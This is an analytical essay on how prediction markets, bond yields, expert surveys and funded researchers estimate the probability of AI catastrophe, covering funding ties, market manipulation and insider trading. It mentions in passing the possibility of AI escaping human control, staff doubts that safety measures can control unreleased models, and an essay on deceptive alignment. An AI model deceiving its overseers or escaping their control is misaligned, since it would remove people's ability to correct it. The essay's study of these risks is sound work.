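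Maresca tested the idea in 400 markets, each with ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as traders. Each trader had $10,000 and instructions to maximize its final wealth. Each market's event had a true chance of either 5% or 95%, and each trader received a noisy private clue to that chance. Half of the markets settled after four days and half after two years. Half of each group paid 4% interest, the same as the safe alternative.

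| Market | Average error in the final price | Share of wealth staked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

Waiting added 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of the increase. The error was far smaller than Maresca had expected from theory. An earlier model by the economist Werner Antweiler, which Maresca adapted to his experiment, predicted that an event with a 5% chance, two years away, would trade at about 11 cents. By the cost-of-waiting calculation, any price between 4.6 and 12 cents would have been stable. The calculation shows how far a price can drift, but the simulated prices mostly stayed much closer to 5 cents.

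The experiment probably understates the danger for AI contracts. Each trader's clue was 200 random draws from the true probability, so most traders put a 5% event between 3% and 7%, and there was no worried minority willing to bid 10 cents. Maresca also left out cautious traders, because they rarely used the market in trial runs. The experiment paid interest equal to the safe rate, whereas Kalshi's rate was about 1.5 percentage points below Treasury yields in December 2026.

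A second proposal is to break a distant question into a chain of short ones. For a 2% chance over four years, or about 0.5% a year, an exchange could offer a new one-year contract every January, so that each trader's money is tied up for only a year. But if the exchange pays no interest on that money, a trader who believes the risk is 0.5% shouldn't buy No until Yes costs more than 5.2 cents, which implies a risk about ten times as high. Four contracts in a row at 5.2 cents imply a total risk of 19.4%, the same as the upper limit for the single four-year contract.

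Chains work better when the early questions have less lopsided odds. Suppose a disaster would require AI agents to break into a power company first, and traders see a 20% chance of that within a year. The price should then stay between 19.0 and 23.8 cents, close enough to 20 to be useful. Traders would learn something about the danger within months, but the step from the break-in to the disaster would again be unlikely and distant.

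Manski suggests asking people directly for their probabilities instead of using a market, and rewarding them under a scoring rule like Probability Football's. A survey can sample the population of interest, whereas a market includes only those who choose to trade. A survey also shows how beliefs are spread, which for AI risk matters as much as the average. A price of 10 cents could come from a group in which everyone says 10%, or from one in which a tenth are certain of disaster and the rest dismiss it.

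Scoring forecasts against the outcome still means waiting for it. Some researchers therefore propose rewarding each forecaster for coming close to the median answer of a separate group. They could pay out within days, even on questions about extinction. They hope that the truth is the easiest answer for people to converge on when they can't consult each other.

Polymarket settles disputed contracts in a similar way. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on what happened, and the losing side forfeits some of its stake to the winners. Astral Codex Ten judges that this works most of the time and identifies only one serious failure, a contract on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine. People holding Yes pressed for a new vote when few well-informed voters were paying attention. The voters could at least look up a public event, whereas forecasters trying to match one another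 on the chance of an AI catastrophe have nothing to check, and the easiest number to converge on may be one that a well-known researcher has already published.

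## AI probabilities from markets and from funded researchers compared

Suppose a funded researcher puts the chance of some AI disaster before 2036 at 12%. A contract on the same disaster trades at 5 cents, and the price is a fair measure of what traders believe. To see what the gap of seven percentage points can reveal, split each estimate into parts:

estimate = truth + bias + chance error

The truth is the probability that a well-informed person with no stake in the answer would give on today's evidence. Bias is a consistent lean towards alarm or reassurance, whether it comes from salary, temperament or ignorance. Chance error is whatever would average out over many similar questions. Subtracting the market's estimate from the researcher's leaves:

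gap = (researcher's bias − market's bias) + (researcher's chance error − market's chance error)

Subtracting the market's probability from the researcher's cancels out the true probability of an AI disaster, which is useful because nobody knows it. But the gap doesn't show how biased each source is. If the gap is seven points, the researcher's estimate could be seven points too high and the market's correct, or the market's could be seven points too low and the researcher's correct. Both could also be too high, the researcher's by nine points and the market's by two. Adding sources doesn't help, since three sources give only two independent gaps for three unknown biases.

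Comparing the two sources also fails to reveal any bias they share. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have an excellent record in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. If any later model beat 3.5 hours,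 all three groups were too low, but the experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.1 hours, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

Two estimates can also agree because one copies the other. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about AI risk. The models' estimate of 10% matches the median answer of AI researchers in the most recent survey to use that question. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably echo expert polls in the training data.

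### Making two estimates comparable

Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels out the true probability only if both concern the same event, with the same deadline, conditions and definitions. Public estimates of AI risk rarely match on all four.

People who state their "p(doom)" often mean different events. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. He lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

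Researchers' estimates of AI risk often lack a deadline. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as putting the risk of human extinction at about 50%, but the statement it cites gives no date for it. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and no danger in that case, his overall estimate would be only 35%.

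Some warnings include no probability. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, the researcher who bet against US Treasuries, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". "Meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%, so the gap between his estimate and a market's can't be calculated.

Errors caused by definitions are the hardest to notice. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a $100 billion loss is closer to a very bad year for fraud than to human extinction. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled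 crime to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a one-in-four chance that the figure reaches $93 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

Estimates of different events can still be usefully compared when one event includes the other. Extinction is also a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so a consistent person can't think extinction is more likely than such a catastrophe. If a group gives the catastrophe a lower probability than a researcher gives extinction, they disagree about the catastrophe by at least the difference between those probabilities.

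### A contract on an announcement

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires only that OpenAI announce that it has attained AGI, according to the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and the exchange checks the outcome with OpenAI. The contract's prices are therefore not a direct forecast of when AGI will arrive. In April 2026 they implied a 15% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

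AGI could arrive without an announcement from OpenAI, because another company could build it first or OpenAI could build it and keep quiet. OpenAI could also announce AGI when few outsiders agree. When it released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the AGI era might have begun, according to a *Bloomberg* article published in Greek by Insider.gr. Such a hint should raise the price of the contract even if traders learn nothing new about what Astra can do.

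The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how large the difference might be. Its question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Together, these imply a roughly 20% chance by 2039.

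Kalshi's traders gave a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by a deadline ten years before the panel's. If the traders and the panel are both right, at least 24 of those 44 percentage points must come from cases in which OpenAI announces an AGI that the panel would not recognise. Treating 44% as the market's probability of AGI and subtracting the panel's 20% would therefore suggest a bias that may not exist.

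A similar contract, with a deadline of 31 December 2025, has expired. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists $358,000 of trading by 1,000 traders, with late trades at a tenth of a cent. The contract's rules accepted an announcement by any official representative of the company and named a consensus of credible reporting as a second source. Small differences in such rules can decide how a contract resolves if an executive says something ambiguous on a podcast.

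Panels have the same problem. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released the models.

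### Which AI questions attract money

Traders bet the most money on AI questions that settle soon and concern companies. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. Companies are trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. Such information probably makes prices on release dates more accurate, but employees have none about the date of an AI catastrophe.

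Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* was a medium-sized market in early November 2026. Traders had exchanged $319,365 over eight possible outcomes for the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. The money at risk is normally smaller than this trading volume, because a contract that changes hands five times is counted five times in the volume.

Even there, small probabilities are imprecise. The site showed a 7% chance of a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. Yes cost 11.1 cents and No cost 96.8 cents, and buying No at that price is equivalent to selling Yes for 3.2 cents. The 7% is the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes, one of which must pay $1, would have cost $1.14. A four-point gap between the probability from a market like this and a researcher's estimate could come entirely from the cost of trading.

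| What has to happen | Where | Price or forecast | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% (April 2026) | Real money |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Kalshi | 15% (April 2026) | Real money |
| Anthropic's first public share sale values it at $1.50–1.75 trillion | Polymarket | 65.5% (November 2026) | $319,365 traded over all eight outcomes |
| The median researcher in the next AI Impacts survey gives extremely bad outcomes more than 5% | Manifold | 69% | 49 traders and about 3,300 units of play money |
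| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | Metaculus | Above 95% (since autumn 2023) | Forecasts without stakes |

Only one of these questions mentions extinction. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a bet on what AI researchers will tell a survey, not on whether extinction happens. A trader who is sure that researchers exaggerate should still buy Yes if she expects them to keep exaggerating, so the 69% can't be used to check their answers.

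The Metaculus forecast, which Andrews and Farboodi used in their study of bond yields, is about 75 percentage points higher than the 20% implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for nearly the same year. Most of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Metaculus asked about AI matching human intelligence on a test, which is much easier than the panel's standard of beating nine out of ten professionals in every office job at a reasonable price.

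### What researchers estimate, and who pays them

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers, and Katja Grace has led all four rounds. Her team collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

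The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, so the result depends on who replied. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, only about a third of all invited researchers hold that view, and the true median is below 10%. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and Grace's team thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, where some of the most prominent warnings come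 from. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a more precise question. Its experts estimate the chance that, within some five-year period, AI kills more than a tenth of the people alive when the period began. They give separate answers for slow AI progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The answers in the table come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June.

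| Who | What happens | By when | Probability | Employer or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2050 | 1% | Various employers, on a panel run by a philanthropy-funded institute |
| Median expert, rapid progress | The same | 2050 | 5% | The same |
| Median expert, rapid progress | The same | 2100 | 10% | The same |
| Median AI researcher | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% | Mostly universities and companies |
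| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | No date | 10–25% | Anthropic |
| Marcus Williams | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | OpenAI |

The two 10% figures from groups of experts are for different outcomes. One is the probability of deaths on a vast scale before 2100 if progress is rapid. The other has no deadline and includes a future in which everybody lives but machines are in charge.

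Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has made grants to both the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts. Its influence is clearest in a project the institute ran with 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. A "concerned" group said 20%, and a "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, said 0.12%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff, along with others in the effective altruism movement, suggested the members of the concerned group, which is a more direct form of influence than paying researchers' salaries.

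The skeptical group had the same funder, and its estimate was more than 160 times lower. The institute's 2026 panel also gave much lower estimates than employees of AI companies do. These results would be odd if philanthropic money simply bought alarming estimates. The money could still affect which questions people study or which experts are invited.

Single estimates deserve less weight than medians, regardless of who funds the forecaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who gave 10–20% in August 2026, told CNN that anyone who names such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Choosing a different expert can therefore greatly change the gap between the market and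 researcher probabilities.

### More than 10% within a decade

Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, sees a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He made his estimate public in September 2026 after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning. Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Hubinger gave an event and a deadline and stated no condition, so his claim is easier to check than most.

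GlobalCapital joked that pricing ten-year risk is "a doddle" for bond investors, but did not price this claim. Investors who shared Hubinger's view would want a ten-year real yield about 1.05 points higher. The ten-year TIPS yield touched 2.69% in the middle of that month, which would leave 1.64 points for impatience, ordinary growth and everything else. Chow and colleagues' assumptions for impatience and growth alone add up to 2.8 points, more than the whole yield, so under them it cannot include Hubinger's risk. If impatience is half a point and expected growth is 1%, it can.

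The yield does count against more extreme views. Even if all 2.69% were compensation for extinction risk, with nothing for impatience or growth, it would imply a 23% chance of extinction over ten years. Williams's 70%, if it were an unconditional probability for the whole decade, would add almost 13 points to the ten-year yield. Unless something else is pushing yields down by about ten points, bond investors don't share that view. This won't persuade anyone who thinks investors have never considered the question or can't profit from answering it.

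The closest contract, Kalshi's on an OpenAI announcement, doesn't mention harm. Even if it forecast AGI perfectly, Hubinger's claim would also depend on the chance that AGI kills everyone soon after it arrives. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies, then its chance of arriving within Hubinger's decade is at most 20%. His 10% would require at least half of those cases to end in extinction before the decade is over, unless a less capable AI could cause it. If human-level AI has a 95% chance, as on Metaculus, about one case in nine is enough. Hubinger and a less worried expert could agree on how dangerous AGI is and differ only about when it will arrive, but a market price on its arrival can't show whether that is so.

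The panel's own risk figures are a better comparison for Hubinger's estimate, because the event they cover includes extinction. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. A straight line between the two gives about 2.2% by 2036. Extinction can't be more likely than that, so Hubinger's estimate is at least four and a half times what the median expert would say, even assuming rapid progress. For slow progress, the same calculation gives about 0.36%, and Hubinger's estimate is at least 28 times that.

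That gap doesn't show who is wrong. Hubinger works with unreleased models and may know things that most of the panel don't. He also works among people who chose careers in AI safety, and could mistake their consensus for evidence. About half of the respondents to Grace's survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment at any date. His estimate is therefore less unusual among AI researchers in general than on the panel, although most of the researchers who chose 10% were answering a much broader question than his.

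### Who moves towards whom

Tracking estimates over time might reveal errors that subtracting one estimate from another can't. People who use their evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. A group that keeps revising upwards therefore probably started too low, though a single upward revision may just reflect surprising news.

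The cleanest data come from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's questions in mid-2025 and again in April–May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver. On that scale, 7 is a technology of the decade such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 is comparable to agriculture.

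| Average expected impact | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both groups raised their forecasts, the superforecasters by almost twice as much as the experts, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. This is some evidence that the superforecasters had been too cautious about AI's importance, but it is modest, because 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer and 11% moved down by more than a point. The scale also measures how much AI will matter, and AI could matter enormously without killing anyone.

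Forecasters have been slower to converge on the danger itself. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts in several fields and superforecasters debated global risks. The median expert ended at a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the later project on AI alone, its two groups were still at 20% and 0.12% after eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. Since they remained that far apart, they probably disagree about something more basic than the facts, such as how much to trust any argument about an unprecedented event.

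Grace's surveys show the clearest movement in one direction. In the 2016 survey, her respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds. Because the forecasts moved the same way each time, the early ones were probably too conservative, though each round had different respondents.

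The wording of the question changed researchers' estimates more than eight years of news did. Researchers estimated that machines could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, a difference of 56 years. Between 2016 and 2024, the estimated date for tasks moved by 19 years.

Wording also complicates a comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median year for AGI is often given as 2050. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is only 80% likely. Without that assumption, experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2057. Grace's respondents gave a date 15 years earlier, even though they were asked about machines that can also do physical work. Either they are too optimistic about progress or the panel is too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the forecasts.

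Metaculus forecasters come closest to following the rule. Their forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, and later around the other 13. A fair coin would produce at least 17 heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time, so there is no sign that the forecasters consistently reacted late to releases.

Changes in market opinion are harder to follow in this way. Long-term real yields have risen since 2023, and researchers' fears also rose, but government borrowing and central banks could account for most of the rise in yields. The price of a contract with a deadline should also fall as the deadline approaches if the event hasn't happened. The 2025 contract on an OpenAI announcement dropped to a tenth of a cent because the year was ending, and its traders may have been as hopeful about AGI as before.

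The deadline in a claim about "the next decade" moves forward every time someone repeats the claim. If Hubinger's estimate of the risk were exactly 10%, spread evenly up to September 2036, a year without disaster or relevant news should reduce it to about 9% by September 2027. If he then still said 10% by 2036, he would have become more worried, whereas 10% within the next decade would mean his view of the yearly danger hadn't changed.

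## Whether markets are free of the biases they are meant to check

A gap between a researcher's estimate and a market's reflects the biases of both, so it is a fair test of the researcher only if the market's bias is small. Traders have a reason to be accurate, but a neutral source must also gain nothing from a high or low answer, be independent of the people it is checking, and have enough money and attention behind it.

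### Moving a price instead of predicting it

Some traders can gain more by moving a price than by predicting accurately. Suppose traders put the chance of a survivable AI disaster within four years at 2%, on an exchange that pays no interest, and a campaigner wants newspapers to report 10%. She offers 10 cents for Yes contracts. Hardly anyone sells to her, because selling amounts to buying No at 90 cents, which has an expected return of only about 2.2% a year. The price therefore stays at 10 cents while she spends very little.

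For unlikely disasters, manipulating a price down to reassure people costs more than manipulating it up to alarm them. Suppose traders put the chance at 10%, and a director of an AI company wants the price to be 3 cents. He must sell Yes at 3 cents to everyone who wants it, and the buyers expect to make about 35% a year. If they bring $50,000, he has to tie up $1.6 million for four years and will lose about $117,000 on average. An AI company could afford that, but the high return would keep attracting buyers.

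Traders have also tried to influence how contracts settle. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the disputed vote on how to settle Polymarket's contract on the minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine, holders of Yes waited until all of Polymarket's employees would be out of the office, then argued that an agreement from the previous month had counted after all. On Kalshi, a staff member decides how contracts settle.

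### Traders who own AI shares

*AGI and the EMH* argues that asset prices roughly reflect an average across investors, weighted by wealth. This helps the paper's case, because even if AI enriched only a small elite, that elite's reluctance to save would largely determine the real interest rate. But weighting by wealth also gives the most influence to people with a lot to lose, and many large investors own shares in AI companies.

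Suppose two investors both put the chance of a government ban on new AI models at 5%. One owns AI shares and would lose half her wealth. The other owns a business that competes with AI and would become 50% richer. With γ at 1, she should be willing to pay up to 9.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the ban comes, because she would receive the dollar when she was poorer. He should be willing to sell the contract for anything above 3.4 cents. They could trade at 4 cents or at 9, and an outsider couldn't tell from either price that both investors put the chance at 5%.

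The shareholder in this example is a hedger, someone who trades to offset a loss she would suffer elsewhere. The price she accepts depends on both how likely she thinks the event is and how much it would hurt her. Far more money is probably invested in AI companies than in businesses that would gain from their troubles, so hedging should push up the prices of contracts on bad news about AI.

Hedging in the bond market makes investors look calmer than they are. Someone who fears that her AI shares will collapse can buy government bonds for safety. A pension fund with payments due in 2055 may buy bonds that mature then, whatever its managers think about extinction. These purchases lower yields, and under the Ramsey rule a low yield suggests that investors expect neither a boom nor extinction. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that real rates reflect probabilities reweighted by the value of a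 dollar in each outcome. To undo the weighting, we would need to know what investors own.

The usual reply is that one unbiased trader with enough capital can correct a price. If hedgers have pushed a contract worth 5 cents up to 9, she can sell to them until the price falls to 5, and their motives no longer affect it.

How much capital an unbiased trader needs to correct a price depends on her attitude to risk. Suppose biased traders with $90 million between them believe an event has a 2% chance of happening, and an unbiased trader with $10 million correctly believes the chance is 10%. If they all have a relative risk aversion (γ) of 1, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens will trade at the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, or 2.8 cents. To raise the price to 9 cents, she would need $630 million, seven times as much as everyone else put together. A trader who ignored risk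 could do it by staking $6.9 million, but few people manage money for long by making bets that lose the whole stake nine times out of ten.

Markets can also correct themselves by making good forecasters richer, but that takes many settled bets. A football season provides hundreds, whereas nobody has ever made money from a correct estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The people who have made money from AI were optimistic about AI companies. Investors who bought Nvidia's shares early, for example, now have more money to move prices with because they were right about demand for chips, even though that doesn't make them good judges of AI's dangers.

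AI share prices don't solve the problem, because bad news about safety and bad news about profits both lower them, and the price alone can't separate the two. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that its shares fell below their $83 offer price five days later. On the same day, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether existing safety measures could control unreleased models. CoinGape attributes the fall to worries about spending, since Anthropic has commitments of nearly $901 billion by 2045.

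### Who pays for the forecasting platforms

Metaculus, Manifold and the Forecasting Research Institute have all received money from philanthropies that also pay for AI safety research.

| Recipient | Funder | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | About $11.9 million in five grants |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | At least $17.8 million in grants, plus a $75,000 prize |
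| Manifold | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.24 million recommended in 2023 |
| Manifold | FTX Future Fund | An offer to invest up to $1 million, and a $500,000 grant |

Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus most of its money for the platform itself, but it classed one grant of $532,400, for forecasting tournaments, under risks from advanced AI. The largest grant, of $5.5 million in May 2022, was meant to provide better planning tools for areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI", according to *Metaculus — Platform Development* by Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. A later grant was meant to produce more accurate forecasts on subjects that matter to Open Philanthropy, including AI, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*. That aim gives Open Philanthropy a reason to want correct forecasts about AI.

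The Forecasting Research Institute received $6.3 million in December 2022, partly to "reduce existential risk", according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. It received another $10.1 million in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy also gave $1.07 million from its AI risk budget to set up a panel of AI experts, and $358,850 for forecasts about tests of dangerous abilities in AI systems.

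Despite this funding, the panel's estimates of AI risk are far below those of several laboratory employees. The institute's position may be getting harder, though. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* included a notice that the organization's separate Forecasting Fund was winding down. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, and Coefficient Giving makes its most important forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasters who concluded that AI posed little danger would now be asking for money from a fund whose purpose they had undermined.

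The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which recommended Manifold's grant, also recommended $3.2 million for the team that later became METR, $1.1 million for the AI safety group Redwood Research, and $274,000 for the laboratory of Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of AI doom at 99.99%. A Manifold co-founder who posts as akrolsmir recalls that the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, led the company's first investment round in 2022.

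Manifold's founders were close to the effective altruism movement. A reviewer in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) thought theirs was plausibly the movement's strongest software team, excluding those working on AI safety or earning money to give away. But users set Manifold's prices, and nobody seems to have published a survey comparing Manifold or Metaculus users' views on AI danger with the general public's. People who fear AI may be more likely to join sites that AI safety donors support and discuss, though sceptics who enjoy proving those people wrong may join too.

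Traders and forecasters also rely on information from the people they are supposed to check. Most of what outsiders know about unreleased AI systems comes from the laboratories or from testers the laboratories admit. Suppose funded researchers' estimate of a risk is eight percentage points too high, and traders give that estimate half the weight in their own. The market price is then four points too high, so the gap between the two shows only half of the researchers' bias. Bond traders read the same warnings, though most have no financial tie to the people who write them.

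### Who pays the critics

The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues acknowledges funding from the George and Obie Shultz Fund at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Institute for Humane Studies, an American nonprofit that supports classical liberal scholarship. Neither is known for funding AI safety. The source of funding does not determine whether the paper is right, though the institute may favor markets. Mazlish gave his affiliation as Oxford and its Global Priorities Institute, and the acknowledgments also include Cowen, who was already citing market prices to argue against predictions of doom.

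Open Philanthropy hosts a copy of the earlier forum post because the post won a prize. In March 2023, two months after the post appeared, Open Philanthropy opened a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries. *AGI and the EMH* won one of two $50,000 first prizes (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

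The other winners included the essays *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* lists $225,000 in total prizes under risks from advanced AI. Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave much lower odds of extinction than experts did. Open Philanthropy, which said it had not specifically funded the tournament, called it the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

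These prizes count against the idea that AI safety money only funds alarming claims. They are weaker evidence that the money has no influence, because a contest that asks for challenges will reward them. The judges also warned that they did not endorse every conclusion. A funder could accept the post's argument without changing course. Chow and colleagues wrote that if markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

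The economists and forum writers who convert the yield into a probability often know one another, and some have accepted money from AI safety funders. The bond traders whose behaviour produces the yield are mostly outside this circle. The same rise in the thirty-year real yield is consistent with 2% or 34% extra extinction risk, depending on how much of the rise the person converting it attributes to other causes. Checking the bond price for bias is therefore not enough, because the person doing the conversion may be biased too.

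### When AI company staff trade

OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, told staff in an internal message, according to a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser. OpenAI has not disclosed what its employee traded, so it is unclear whether the employee was connected to those bets.

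Other cases from 2026 did not involve AI events:

| Who | Subject of the bets | Amount | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google software engineer | Google's 2025 list of most-searched people | $2.7 million staked, $1.2 million profit | Charged in May |
| US Army soldier | Removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro | Not given | Charged in April |
| Video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast | MrBeast's videos | About $4,000 | Dismissed, $20,000 penalty |
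| KPMG employee | Companies that KPMG audits | Not given | Reportedly charged |

The figures for the engineer are allegations, as reported in Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026). The other cases come from the same article, Pollard (2026), Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026), and HeadTopics' *Hollywood Quietly Banning Prediction Market Betting on Movie News, Release Dates*. The HeadTopics article also cites an estimate by the law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir of $143 million in suspicious profits over two years, much more than the total from the public cases.

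Insider trading makes a price more accurate. Suppose outsiders put the chance that OpenAI will release a model this month at 40%, and an employee knows that the launch is on schedule. She buys until the price implies a 90% chance. If the launch happens, the price was off by 10 points instead of 60. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information. According to Gizmodo, Polymarket's chief executive has praised the incentive for people to reveal what they know.

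The price of 90 cents, however, mostly reflects what OpenAI's own staff know, so a journalist who uses it to check the company's statements about its schedule is checking the company against its own information. This hardly matters for a launch date, since the company's knowledge is what she wants, but it does matter for an AI risk claim, because the purpose of consulting a market was to get an opinion from outside the laboratories.

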